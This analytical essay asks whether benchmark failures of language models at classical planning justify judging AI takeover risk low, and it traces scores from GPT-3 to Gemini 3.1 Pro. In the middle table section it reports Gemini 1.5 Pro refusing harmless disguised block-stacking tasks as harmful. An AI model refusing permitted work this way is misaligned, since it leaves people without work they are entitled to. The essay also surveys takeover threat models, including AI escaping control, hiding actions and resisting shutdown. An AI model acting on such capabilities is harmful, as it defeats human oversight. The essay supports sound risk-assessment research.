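# Whether measured limits on language-model planning are stable enough to ground risk judgments

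## Planning tests and the argument from failure to low risk

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out, before it acts, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. The field is decades old, and most of its programs find plans by explicit search. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, instead learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2022, a group at Arizona State University led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati began testing language models on the planning field's standard exercises, and the models did badly.

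Some people took these and similar failures as a reason to worry less about AI. They reasoned, roughly, that a machine that can't plan how to restack a few blocks is unlikely to be able to plan an escape from human control. Newer models now do much better on these exercises. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the best of them performed roughly as well as leading planning programs. So it matters how much the argument for worrying less depended on the failures lasting.

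### A planning task with three blocks

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. The solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models, use the textbook definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which are facts that must already hold, and effects of two kinds: facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, del(*a*). If the current state *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), the solver may take the action, and the new state is

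*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action removes from the state *s* the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true. The action is allowed only if *s* contains all of its preconditions. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when the solver takes it and the final state satisfies the goal.

Blocksworld is the field's best-known toy example. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time. Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table and the hand is empty. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. There are four actions:

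| Action | Allowed only when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

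A natural first attempt takes the goal in the order it is written and puts A on B first: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. All four actions are allowed, and they achieve half of the goal. The other half requires B on C, but the next action, picking up B, is not allowed because A is on top of it. Stopping after the fourth action also fails, because B is still on the table.

A valid plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. No plan can take fewer than six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two. The slight difficulty is that the two halves of the goal interfere with each other, so someone who knows every rule in the table can still choose the wrong order. This hardly matters with three blocks, which can be arranged in only 13 ways, so a solver can try everything. Five blocks can be arranged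 in 501 ways and ten in about 59 million.

Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that divides a task between two files. The domain file sets out the kinds of fact and the actions, which is what the table above does. The task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal. For the three blocks its core is two lines:

```
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
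(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Two kinds of program work with these files. A plan validator, such as VAL, replays a proposed plan action by action to check whether it is valid. It rejects an invalid plan even if the plan looks sensible, and accepts any valid plan, however clumsy. For example, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues print a six-action plan from OpenAI's GPT-4 for a task that four actions would solve, and rightly count it as a success. A classical planner, such as Fast Downward or LAMA, finds a plan by searching through the states that the actions can produce. It learns nothing from text, and the names used in the files do not affect its search.

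Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models lack guarantees of soundness, meaning that every plan the solver returns is valid, and completeness, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. A validator can make up for the lack of soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but there is no equally simple remedy for the lack of completeness.

### Ordinary language models and reasoning models

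An ordinary language model, such as GPT-4, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The time it takes depends on the answer's length, not on the question's difficulty. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well) to write long intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first that many people used.

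In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1 within a week of its release and distinguished it sharply from earlier models. They described the earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as a system that OpenAI seemed to have trained as an "approximate reasoner". They acknowledged that this was partly guesswork, because OpenAI had kept both the design and the intermediate text secret. A hundred tasks cost them $1.80 with GPT-4 and $42.12 with o1-preview, mostly because users pay for the hidden intermediate text. Fast Downward, running on a personal computer, solved each of their 600 small Blocksworld tasks in about a quarter of a second, at almost no cost.

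### Kambhampati's approximate-retrieval view

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that language models can write fluent essays yet fail at stacking blocks because they perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it can't be relied on even to recite what it has seen. Kambhampati attributed both the models' inventiveness and their fabrications to this inexact retrieval. He compared the models to a vast, unreliable memory and to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, the quick and intuitive side of human thinking. Planning belongs to System 2, the slow and deliberate side, and Kambhampati saw nothing in the way these models are built or trained that would supply it.

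Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, added an argument from computing time. For some yes-or-no questions in logic, no procedure is sure to finish within any fixed time. An ordinary model answers such a question as quickly as any other, so it can't be working the answer out. This is a good argument against a model that answers at once, but a much weaker one against a model that first writes thousands of tokens, and writes more for some questions than for others. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that step-by-step prompting or training changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That may be so, but then the argument covers only one way of using a language model.

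The view is hard to test because good retrieval looks like reasoning. Kambhampati compared the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate the first time anyone asked it. Now a correct answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model's training data, which covers much of the web, includes nearly all of those lists.

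His group got around this by obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a planning task with unrelated words or random strings while leaving the logic unchanged. In their "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", unstacking "feast" and stacking "overcome", while one block "craves" another if it is on top of it. The valid plan for the three blocks becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A classical planner solves this exactly as before. On the retrieval view, the accuracy of a system that relies mainly on remembered text about blocks should collapse. GPT-4's did, falling from about a third of the tasks to fewer than one in twenty.

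If a model retrieves its answers, as this view holds, then checking a plan should be no easier for it than producing one, even if checking is computationally easier in general. Kambhampati and colleagues reported this pattern for a related puzzle, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them, and letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had produced by chance.

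They also distinguished knowledge of a domain from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a working plan. A model may have been trained on many descriptions of block towers and still put A on B too early. When they relaxed the tasks so that actions no longer interfered with one another, the models produced more working plans, as one would expect if assembly was the weak point.

Kambhampati's view was harder to test on models given further training. He allowed that a model trained on many solved planning tasks might guess better, but held that this would only turn planning into another kind of memory. On that reading, a model's failures are evidence that it can't plan, while any success after training is attributed to memory. Success on obfuscated tasks would count against the view, so later results on those tasks carry more weight than results on tasks with familiar names.

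Kambhampati still saw a use for language models in planning. The same group proposed "LLM-Modulo" systems, in which a language model suggests plans and outside programs check them, sending back criticism until a plan passes.

### The argument in four premises

A test score by itself describes only the models tested, but a theory of why they failed can support a forecast about future models. The retrieval view came to matter for risk because it offers such a theory. If planning failure follows from what language models are, future models should fail too. The argument from planning failure to low risk has four premises.

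1. Measurement: tested models fail at planning tasks.
2. Bound: the failure shows what the model, or a system built on it, cannot do.
3. Persistence: the limit will hold for as long as the decision relies on it.
4. Relevance: the feared harm needs that kind of planning.

Therefore the harm is unlikely in that period. This reasoning is an inability argument, an argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require.

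The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 66% chance (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). Refuting a premise removes this argument for low risk, but it doesn't show that the harm is likely. There may be other reasons to think the risk is low, such as good safeguards or a model with no tendency to do harm.

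The Bound premise mentions systems because hardly anyone has to use a language model alone. A model that can't solve the three-block task may still be able to translate it into PDDL for the planner Fast Downward to solve. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, cites a program that combined a language model with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

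Relevance comes, oddly enough, from the people who worry most. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, confined his case for concern to systems with three properties, one of which is "agentic planning". By this he meant, in the definition that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces, making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out in pursuit of objectives. If the danger requires planning on the worriers' own account, a sceptic only has to show that the planning is missing. (Whether restacking blocks is the same kind of planning is another matter.)

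### Who has drawn the inference

Nearly the whole argument appears in the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), an August press release about work by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The team had tested for "emergent abilities", meaning skills that appear in larger models without anyone having trained for them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the fear was that bigger models would acquire "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning", which is Relevance. He said the tests had shown no emergent complex reasoning. The team attributed what the models could do to their ability to follow instructions and examples, along with memory and fluency. The university added that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", which is Persistence with no time limit. The conclusion was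 that language models pose no existential threat and that regulation based on such a threat would be premature.

Two things weaken the release's argument about planning. The experiments did not use planning tasks, so the Measurement premise rests on a broader and vaguer finding about reasoning. OpenAI also released o1-preview the following month. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, said more cautiously in the same release that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

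Baum, a risk analyst at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, drew the inference from the planning literature itself, and with a good deal more care. He listed six capabilities, C1 to C6, that an AI might need in order to take over the world, plus dangerous goals, C7, and wrote the risk as

*R* = *P*ₜ(C1 … C6) × *P*ₖ(C7),

where *P*ₜ is the probability that the AI is able to take over and *P*ₖ the probability that catastrophe follows if it is. C2 is "strategizing", the ability to make plans for distant goals even against intelligent opposition. Baum called it arguably the most important capability of all, cited the Arizona group's results among the evidence that current models were poor at it, and put *P*ₜ for those models at low or perhaps very low. He declined to call it zero, partly because the models might have abilities that nobody had yet found.

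Baum's version differs from the others in relying little on Persistence. He thought that current models needed no governance focused mainly on takeover. He thought the risk from future models was probably low, but said that experts disagreed too much to rely on that view, and he recommended watching for warning signs, including gains in these same capabilities. Omitting these caveats would make his claim much stronger than it was.

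Other versions of the argument differ mainly in how long their conclusions are supposed to hold. According to TechSpot, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that language models lacked planning, among other things, and would never lead to human-level AI. More cautiously, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgment that today's systems cannot bring about a loss of human control. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning and at several other things, such as hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. This judgment applies to systems as of September 2026 and needs to be reassessed with every generation of models.

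The people who reported the planning failures mostly did not infer from them that risk was low. Kambhampati did write, in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and again in the longer article, that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, one could stymie it with a simple planning problem. He labelled the remark tongue-in-cheek both times, so it seems a weak basis for Baum to count him among the critics of takeover fears. In their joint paper, Kambhampati and colleagues took a position closer to the opposite. They found the rush to build AI agents concerning precisely because the models could not plan, and acting without that ability was "a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

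Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is a similar case. His 2025 essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* cites failures on a disc-moving puzzle as a reason to doubt that such models would reach human-level AI, and describes their uses over "at least the next decade" as limited. This is a strong Persistence claim, but Marcus did not conclude that the risk was low. He wrote that he would not trust such a system with global infrastructure, and that safety was unlikely without reliability.

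### How long the limit has to hold

Persistence contains the phrase "for as long as the decision relies on it", and decisions differ enormously in this respect.

Suppose a company has finished a model and must decide whether to offer it to customers over the internet (company safety frameworks call for such decisions). Its testers find that the model can't carry out long plans, and the company expects to replace it within a year. The limit then has to last about a year for this one model. The model itself won't change, but people could learn to use it better through better prompts, added tools or further training. If someone does get it to carry out long plans, the company can withdraw it.

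*Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) advises that policy should address existing threats such as fake news and leave aside hypothetical future ones. Now suppose a legislature in early 2025 follows this advice and passes a law, meant to last ten years, that exempts language models from any duty to test for loss of control. Persistence must then hold for every language model that anyone builds before 2035, including models made by methods not yet invented. Repealing the law would also take much longer than switching off a server.

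Suppose, for illustration, that the limit has an 80% chance of lasting through any given year. The company's decision then rests on a premise with an 80% chance of being true, while the legislature's needs the limit to last ten years, which has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The yearly chance is surely not constant. It should also be higher for the company, since one fixed model is easier to vouch for than a decade of new ones, and that widens the gap.

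A theory such as approximate retrieval could in principle give a reason to expect the same failure year after year, but only for the kind of system it describes. The theory could be right about GPT-4 and still not support the ten-year law if developers have moved on to a different kind of system that is still called a language model. Tayyar Madabushi allowed that "a completely different technology" might one day be dangerous, but saw no sign of one coming. Five months earlier, Valmeekam and colleagues, whose group had done more than any other to document the planning failures, had judged o1 to be fundamentally different in nature from earlier language models.

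## How planning scores changed from GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The Arizona State group first published PlanBench in 2022, when GPT-3 and its variants were the models to test. The group has since tested newer models on one part of the benchmark, a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks. Each task has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 actions to solve. A program could solve tasks this small in a moment by brute-force search.

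The model reads the rules, the starting state and the goal in ordinary English and has to write out a plan. A "zero-shot" prompt contains nothing else, while a "one-shot" prompt adds one solved example. Valmeekam and colleagues used English because ordinary models did better with it than with PDDL, so the scores are on the generous side. They also set the same 600 tasks in the Mystery version. These were the zero-shot results by September 2024, in tasks solved out of 600:

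| System | Kind | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary model | 143 | Refused |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary model | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary model | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary model | 329 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Ordinary model | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary model | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 587 | 317 |
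| Fast Downward | Classical planner | 600 | 600 |

After two years of larger and more expensive models, the best ordinary model on plain Blocksworld, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 had the highest Mystery Blocksworld score of any ordinary model with either prompt, 4.3%, which it reached when the prompt included a solved example.

The plain scores also varied with the prompt. Adding a solved example cut Llama 3.1 405B's score from 62.6% to 47.3% and the smaller Llama 3 70B's from 34% to 13%. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than the older GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused the tasks as harmful, presumably because they mention attacks and pain.

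The models' failure to see that the disguised tasks were about blocks can't fully explain their low Mystery scores. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this explanation by putting a full translation of the disguised names in the prompt. Language models translate well, so a model that could reason from the rules should then have done about as well as on plain Blocksworld, but GPT-4's score rose only to 10%.

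### o1-preview in September 2024

o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery tasks. The Mystery vocabulary had been public for some time, though, and could have entered o1's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a fresh disguise in which every name was a random string such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". o1-preview solved 37.3% of these tasks, where earlier models had solved none. The cheaper o1-mini managed 3.5%, according to the group's longer study the following month, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

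o1-preview did worse on larger tasks. The group tested it on 110 plain Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 actions, and it solved 23.6% of them. Most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 actions.

Some decline is unavoidable because a single wrong action spoils the whole plan, but the decline was much steeper than that would explain. Suppose every action has the same chance of being right, and a typical plan in the original set takes eight actions. A success rate of 97.8% then means that about 99.7% of actions are right, and plans of 30 actions should still succeed about 92% of the time. Either each step gets harder as the tasks grow, or something else lowered the scores. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit on intermediate text was at least part of the cause. The amount of this text levelled off on the longer tasks, as if OpenAI had capped it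 in the preview version, and they noted that a cap might be holding the scores down.

The October study also tested o1-preview in an LLM-Modulo loop with a plan checker. After seven rounds, the combined system solved 98.2% of the same 110 tasks, at a total cost of $139 instead of $52. So the 23.6% that o1-preview scored in one attempt without a checker shouldn't be read as the upper limit of what people could get from it on tasks of that size.

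The study also tested Logistics and Sokoban. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks under their ordinary names and 52% in a disguised version. Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. o1-preview solved 12.7% of 55 small Sokoban tasks, and the checker loop raised this to 43.6%. Llama 3.1 405B had solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that Sokoban belongs to a harder class of problem than Blocksworld and Logistics, which have quick general procedures for deciding whether a plan exists. Nobody knows such a procedure for Sokoban.

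Even so, o1-preview was an impractical way to solve block-stacking problems. It took an average of 40 seconds on a plain task, 83 on a Mystery task and 111 on a task with random strings. Fast Downward was roughly 150 to 420 times faster. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in less than a week, and concluded that evaluations of reasoning models should report cost and guarantees alongside accuracy. That is good advice for anyone choosing a planner, but it does little to support the argument for low risk, because a price of 42 cents a task would deter hardly anyone.

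### Whether o1 refuted the deflationary claim

Valmeekam and colleagues did not think o1 had refuted the claim that language models only retrieve and so can't plan. They still applied the claim to ordinary models, whose Mystery scores they took as a sign of their "essentially approximate retrieval nature", but they put o1 in a new class. They were following OpenAI, which had restarted its model numbers at 1 to mark the break.

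A model's class depends on how the developer trained it, not on how well it plans, so one can assign the class before seeing the model's score. Otherwise, every model that succeeded could be moved to a new class, and the claim about the old class could never turn out false. Valmeekam and colleagues did not sort the models by success, since they counted o1-mini as a reasoning model although it solved fewer plain tasks than Llama 3.1 405B.

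Later results mostly support the division. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) ran five models on 100 Mystery Blocksworld tasks, three times each. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 solved 83.7%, 81.0% and 79.7%, while the ordinary model DeepSeek V3 solved 10.3%. The two DeepSeek models are the best comparison because they share a base model, so the gap of nearly 70 points between them must come mainly from R1's later training and its long intermediate text.

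DeepSeek V3's 10.3% is poor, but more than twice what any ordinary model had managed in 2024. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld tasks to Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary model from 2024, and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless tokens. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with all the original names to 40.0% with none of them, a large drop but no collapse. However, their tasks were easier, since half of those in the pool they drew from needed four actions or fewer, and in some the goal already held at the start. Their prompt also told the model to reason through the states before answering. It seems that ordinary models can do a little planning without familiar names when the plans are very short.

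So the claim about ordinary models has held up fairly well. A judgment about risk needs something different, a forecast of whether the best system available next year will fail at planning. The probability of failure is

*P*(fail) = *P*(fail | ordinary) × *P*(ordinary) + *P*(fail | other) × *P*(other),

where "ordinary" means that next year's best system is still an ordinary language model, and "other" means that it is something else. The retrieval view bears only on the first factor. Take someone in early 2024 who accepted the view completely and set that factor to 1. Suppose they also gave a 70% chance that the best system a year later would be of the ordinary kind, and a 50% chance that any other kind would fail. Their forecast of failure comes to 0.7 + 0.15, or 85%. Had they thought a new kind of system more likely than not, say 60%, the forecast would have been 70%. The difference comes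 entirely from a guess about what AI companies would train next, and experiments with block stacking contain no evidence about that.

The improvement may not have required training a new model from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues' best guess was that OpenAI had built o1 by modifying GPT-4o, which had solved none of the 600 Mystery tasks zero-shot. If so, that score was a poor guide to what OpenAI could build from GPT-4o within months.

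The argument for low risk needs the deflationary claim to be true of AI systems built on language models, and o1 refuted that version of the claim for small tasks. It did not refute the version limited to models that answer immediately. In late 2024, one could still argue that the larger tasks were the real test and that reasoning models failed them.

### New tasks from the planning competition

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much larger tasks in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They published the study in November 2025 and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* when they revised it in 2026. All three are planning researchers, and they tested the models much as researchers in their field test planning programs.

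They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. Besides Blocksworld and Sokoban, the domains involve serving sandwiches to children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles with robots (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), directing planetary rovers (Rovers), tightening nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport). The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench's 600 tasks have at most 5. The largest lift task has 470 passengers.

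Each model received a single prompt with the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. It got one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it, or call a planner. The validator VAL then checked the plan. The classical planner LAMA got 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues also set every task a second time with random strings for names. The scores below combine the two versions of the study:

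| System | Kind | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary model | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary model | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning model | 155 | 146 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 | 6% |
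| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 | None |
| Best planner | Classical planner | 234 | Names don't matter | None |

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. Most of the gap comes from GPT-5 being a reasoning model, which GPT-4.1 is not, rather than from four months of progress. The first version of DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, had come out earlier, in January 2025, and solved 157. Valmeekam and colleagues' division between the two kinds of model also holds on these tasks, which another group designed.

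Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models. It solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, which is a small lead because chance alone could easily move a score by about nine on another 360 tasks of the same kind. The word "rival" in the revised title is therefore about right, since "beat" would overstate the result.

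The totals also don't show how much results differed between domains. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204, but GPT-5 did far better in Childsnack and Spanner, with 83 tasks to LAMA's 33, and worse in most of the other six domains, with 122 to LAMA's 171. In Rovers, one of those six, several vehicles have to divide the work, and GPT-5 solved only 14 tasks to LAMA's 34.

GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while the planner LAMA solved only 15. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners along the way. Each spanner works only once. It is easy to see from the rules that the worker must collect enough spanners before reaching the gate, because there is no way back. LAMA probably missed this because it guides its search with estimates that ignore the facts an action makes false. These estimates treat a used spanner as still usable, so one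 spanner appears to be enough for every nut.

The models also wrote plans with more than 500 actions, several of which passed the check. To have at least a 50% chance of completing 500 actions without a mistake, a model must get no more than about one action in 720 wrong. o1-preview had failed three quarters of the tasks that needed 20 to 40 actions. The two sets of tasks aren't the same, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

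The language models and the planners ran on very different hardware. LAMA used a single core and less memory than a good laptop has, while Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The exact hardware behind Google's and OpenAI's models is not public. With more time and memory, the planners might have solved more tasks. The scores support the narrower claim that a general-purpose model without tools solves about as many of these tasks as a specialised program does within the limits the researchers set. Running the models has also become less expensive. The GPT-5 runs cost about $100. If this covers both versions of all 360 tasks, it comes to 14 cents a task, a third of what o1-preview had cost on tasks with five blocks or fewer.

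People have since both overstated and understated models' planning record. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) says the models in this study produced valid plans for tasks of up to 477 blocks, and plans of up to 1,194 steps. But 477 is the number of blocks in the largest task in the set, whether or not a model solved it, and 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues understated the record by citing a 2023 paper for the statement that "frontier models" solve fewer than 3% of standard planning tasks, although the models in that paper had long since stopped being frontier models.

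### Disguised names and recall

Accuracy collapsed for non-reasoning models without the familiar names, as the retrieval view predicts. Llama 3.1 405B solved 99% fewer PlanBench problems in the Mystery version, and GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 competition tasks to solving none. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 46% fewer problems in the Mystery version and 62% fewer when the names were random strings. Among the reasoning models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, the drop ranged from 41% for DeepSeek R1 to 6% for the two Gemini models.

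The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, and it doesn't simply shrink as overall scores rise. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original names, but only six more with random strings in their place. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings in four of the eight domains. It went from 21 tasks to 28 in Blocksworld, which equalled LAMA, and from 30 to 39 in Spanner. Part of this will be luck, since each domain had 45 tasks and the model attempted each one once. Even so, these gains would be surprising if the model worked mainly by remembering text about blocks.

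The names still affected how much work the models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote considerably more intermediate text on the disguised tasks that it solved than on the plain ones, and o1-preview had likewise taken more than twice as long on random strings as on plain Blocksworld. Disguising the names made older models fail, but it seems mostly to slow newer ones down. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the most damaging names, which lower success far more than random ones do.

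However, replacing names with random strings leaves a domain's structure intact. Blocksworld always has four actions, two involving one object and two involving a pair, and their preconditions and effects fit together in a characteristic way. Someone who has seen Blocksworld often enough could recognise it under any names, and Corrêa and colleagues report that a model can also recognise familiar domains after renaming. The retrieval view may therefore still hold, since the model might recognise Blocksworld, translate the task back, and then rely on memory as before.

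Corrêa and colleagues don't think recall explains the result. They generated all 360 tasks themselves, and although they can't rule out that some exist online, they consider it unlikely that the models were trained on them. A model that recognises Blocksworld has recovered the names of the actions but still needs a plan for the particular arrangement of blocks. The GPT-4 experiment supports this, since GPT-4 was given the translation and still solved only one task in ten.

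A defender of the retrieval view could reply that the model retrieves a method, even if the answer was not in its training data. One very simple method for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table, then build each tower from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block. A model that retrieves this method needs no search, but it still has to track which blocks are free to move at every step, and a plan for 100 blocks may run to nearly 400 actions.

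This reply is probably partly right. If remembered methods help, models should do worst where no simple method exists, as in Sokoban. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks with the original names and 7 with random strings, while DeepSeek R1 went from 10 to none. LAMA solved 21 both times. But accepting the reply means giving up the part of Kambhampati's view that mattered for risk, which was that models are weak at assembling what they know into a working plan. A system can do this if it recognises what kind of problem it faces, recalls a general method and carries it out correctly over hundreds of steps on a new case. Human experts do much of their planning in the same way, and plans made by retrieval are no less valid.

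### From the 2025 version to the 2026 revision

The two versions of Corrêa and colleagues' study support different conclusions. In the November 2025 version, the best model was GPT-5 and the only planner was LAMA, which dates from 2010. Corrêa and colleagues called GPT-5 competitive with LAMA on the original tasks. They took its drop on disguised tasks, which removed familiar names, as a sign that the models still depended on those names, and said they did not mean to claim that language models could replace planners. A sceptic could reasonably cite the disguised tasks, of which GPT-5 solved 152 and LAMA solved 204.

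The revision compares stronger models with stronger planners. The best planner's score rose from 204 to 234, and the best model's from 205 to 245. The largest change was on the disguised tasks, where the best model's score rose from 152 to 231, 27 more than LAMA's and three fewer than the best planner's. The revision's conclusion is correspondingly stronger, as its new title shows, and the 2025 remark about dependence on names no longer describes the best model very well.

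The tasks and the prompt hardly changed between versions of the study, so the finding changed because the models were newer. Anyone who cites the study for what "frontier models" can do should therefore give the version. The November 2025 version fairly described that autumn's models but was out of date by the following spring.

### Why the scores don't form one curve

These results don't belong on one chart because they come from different sets of tasks. GPT-4 scored 35% in 2023 and o1-preview scored 98% in 2024, while GPT-5 solved 57% of the competition tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68%. On a single chart, planning ability would appear to have dropped by 41 points in the year after o1-preview and then partly recovered.

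PlanBench's fixed set covers one domain, with at most five blocks and prompts in English. The competition tasks cover eight domains, some with hundreds of objects, and their prompts are in PDDL. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 84% of Ishay and Lee's Mystery tasks from PlanBench and 41% of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised competition tasks. Because the model was the same, it doesn't explain the difference. Scores are comparable within each set, and both sets show a large rise.

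Models now also score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 97.0% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld tasks without tools. It did equally well on a disguised version of Logistics. A few years earlier, no model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. But Mystery Blocksworld is now a weak test of whether models rely on retrieval, because Valmeekam and colleagues printed the complete key to the disguise in the appendix of their 2024 paper, where any later model may have read it. The competition tasks with fresh random strings are better evidence.

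La Malfa and colleagues' other results are harder to interpret. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3% of the Mystery tasks and 49.3% of the plain Logistics tasks. Averaged over four PlanBench domains, it solved about 28%, against 77% for the smaller and older GPT-5-mini. A difference in settings, such as how much intermediate text GPT-5.4 wrote before answering, seems a more likely explanation than a loss of planning ability. The grading was also less reliable than in the other studies, because a language model rather than a validator judged whether each plan was right. When it graded the same Logistics answers three times, GPT-5.4's score varied by 10 points. With only 50 tasks per run, these figures are weak evidence either way.

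No scores on the competition tasks seem to have appeared yet for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026), by the same three researchers and a colleague, comes closest, but it gives the model a different job. The researchers wanted optimal plans, meaning the shortest possible ones. A standard search method called A* finds them if it has a good estimate of how many actions remain from any state, but it guarantees the shortest plan only if the estimate is never too high. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write such an estimate for each domain, together with a proof that the estimate is never too high. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, then accepted or rejected it.

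The estimate for the lift domain gives an idea of what this involves. Every waiting passenger must board and later leave, which takes two actions. Every passenger already in the lift must leave, which takes one. The lift must also travel to each floor where someone has to get on or off, and each trip takes at least one move. The number of remaining actions is therefore at least

2*W* + *R* + *F*,

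where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* the number riding and *F* the number of other floors that the lift still has to visit.

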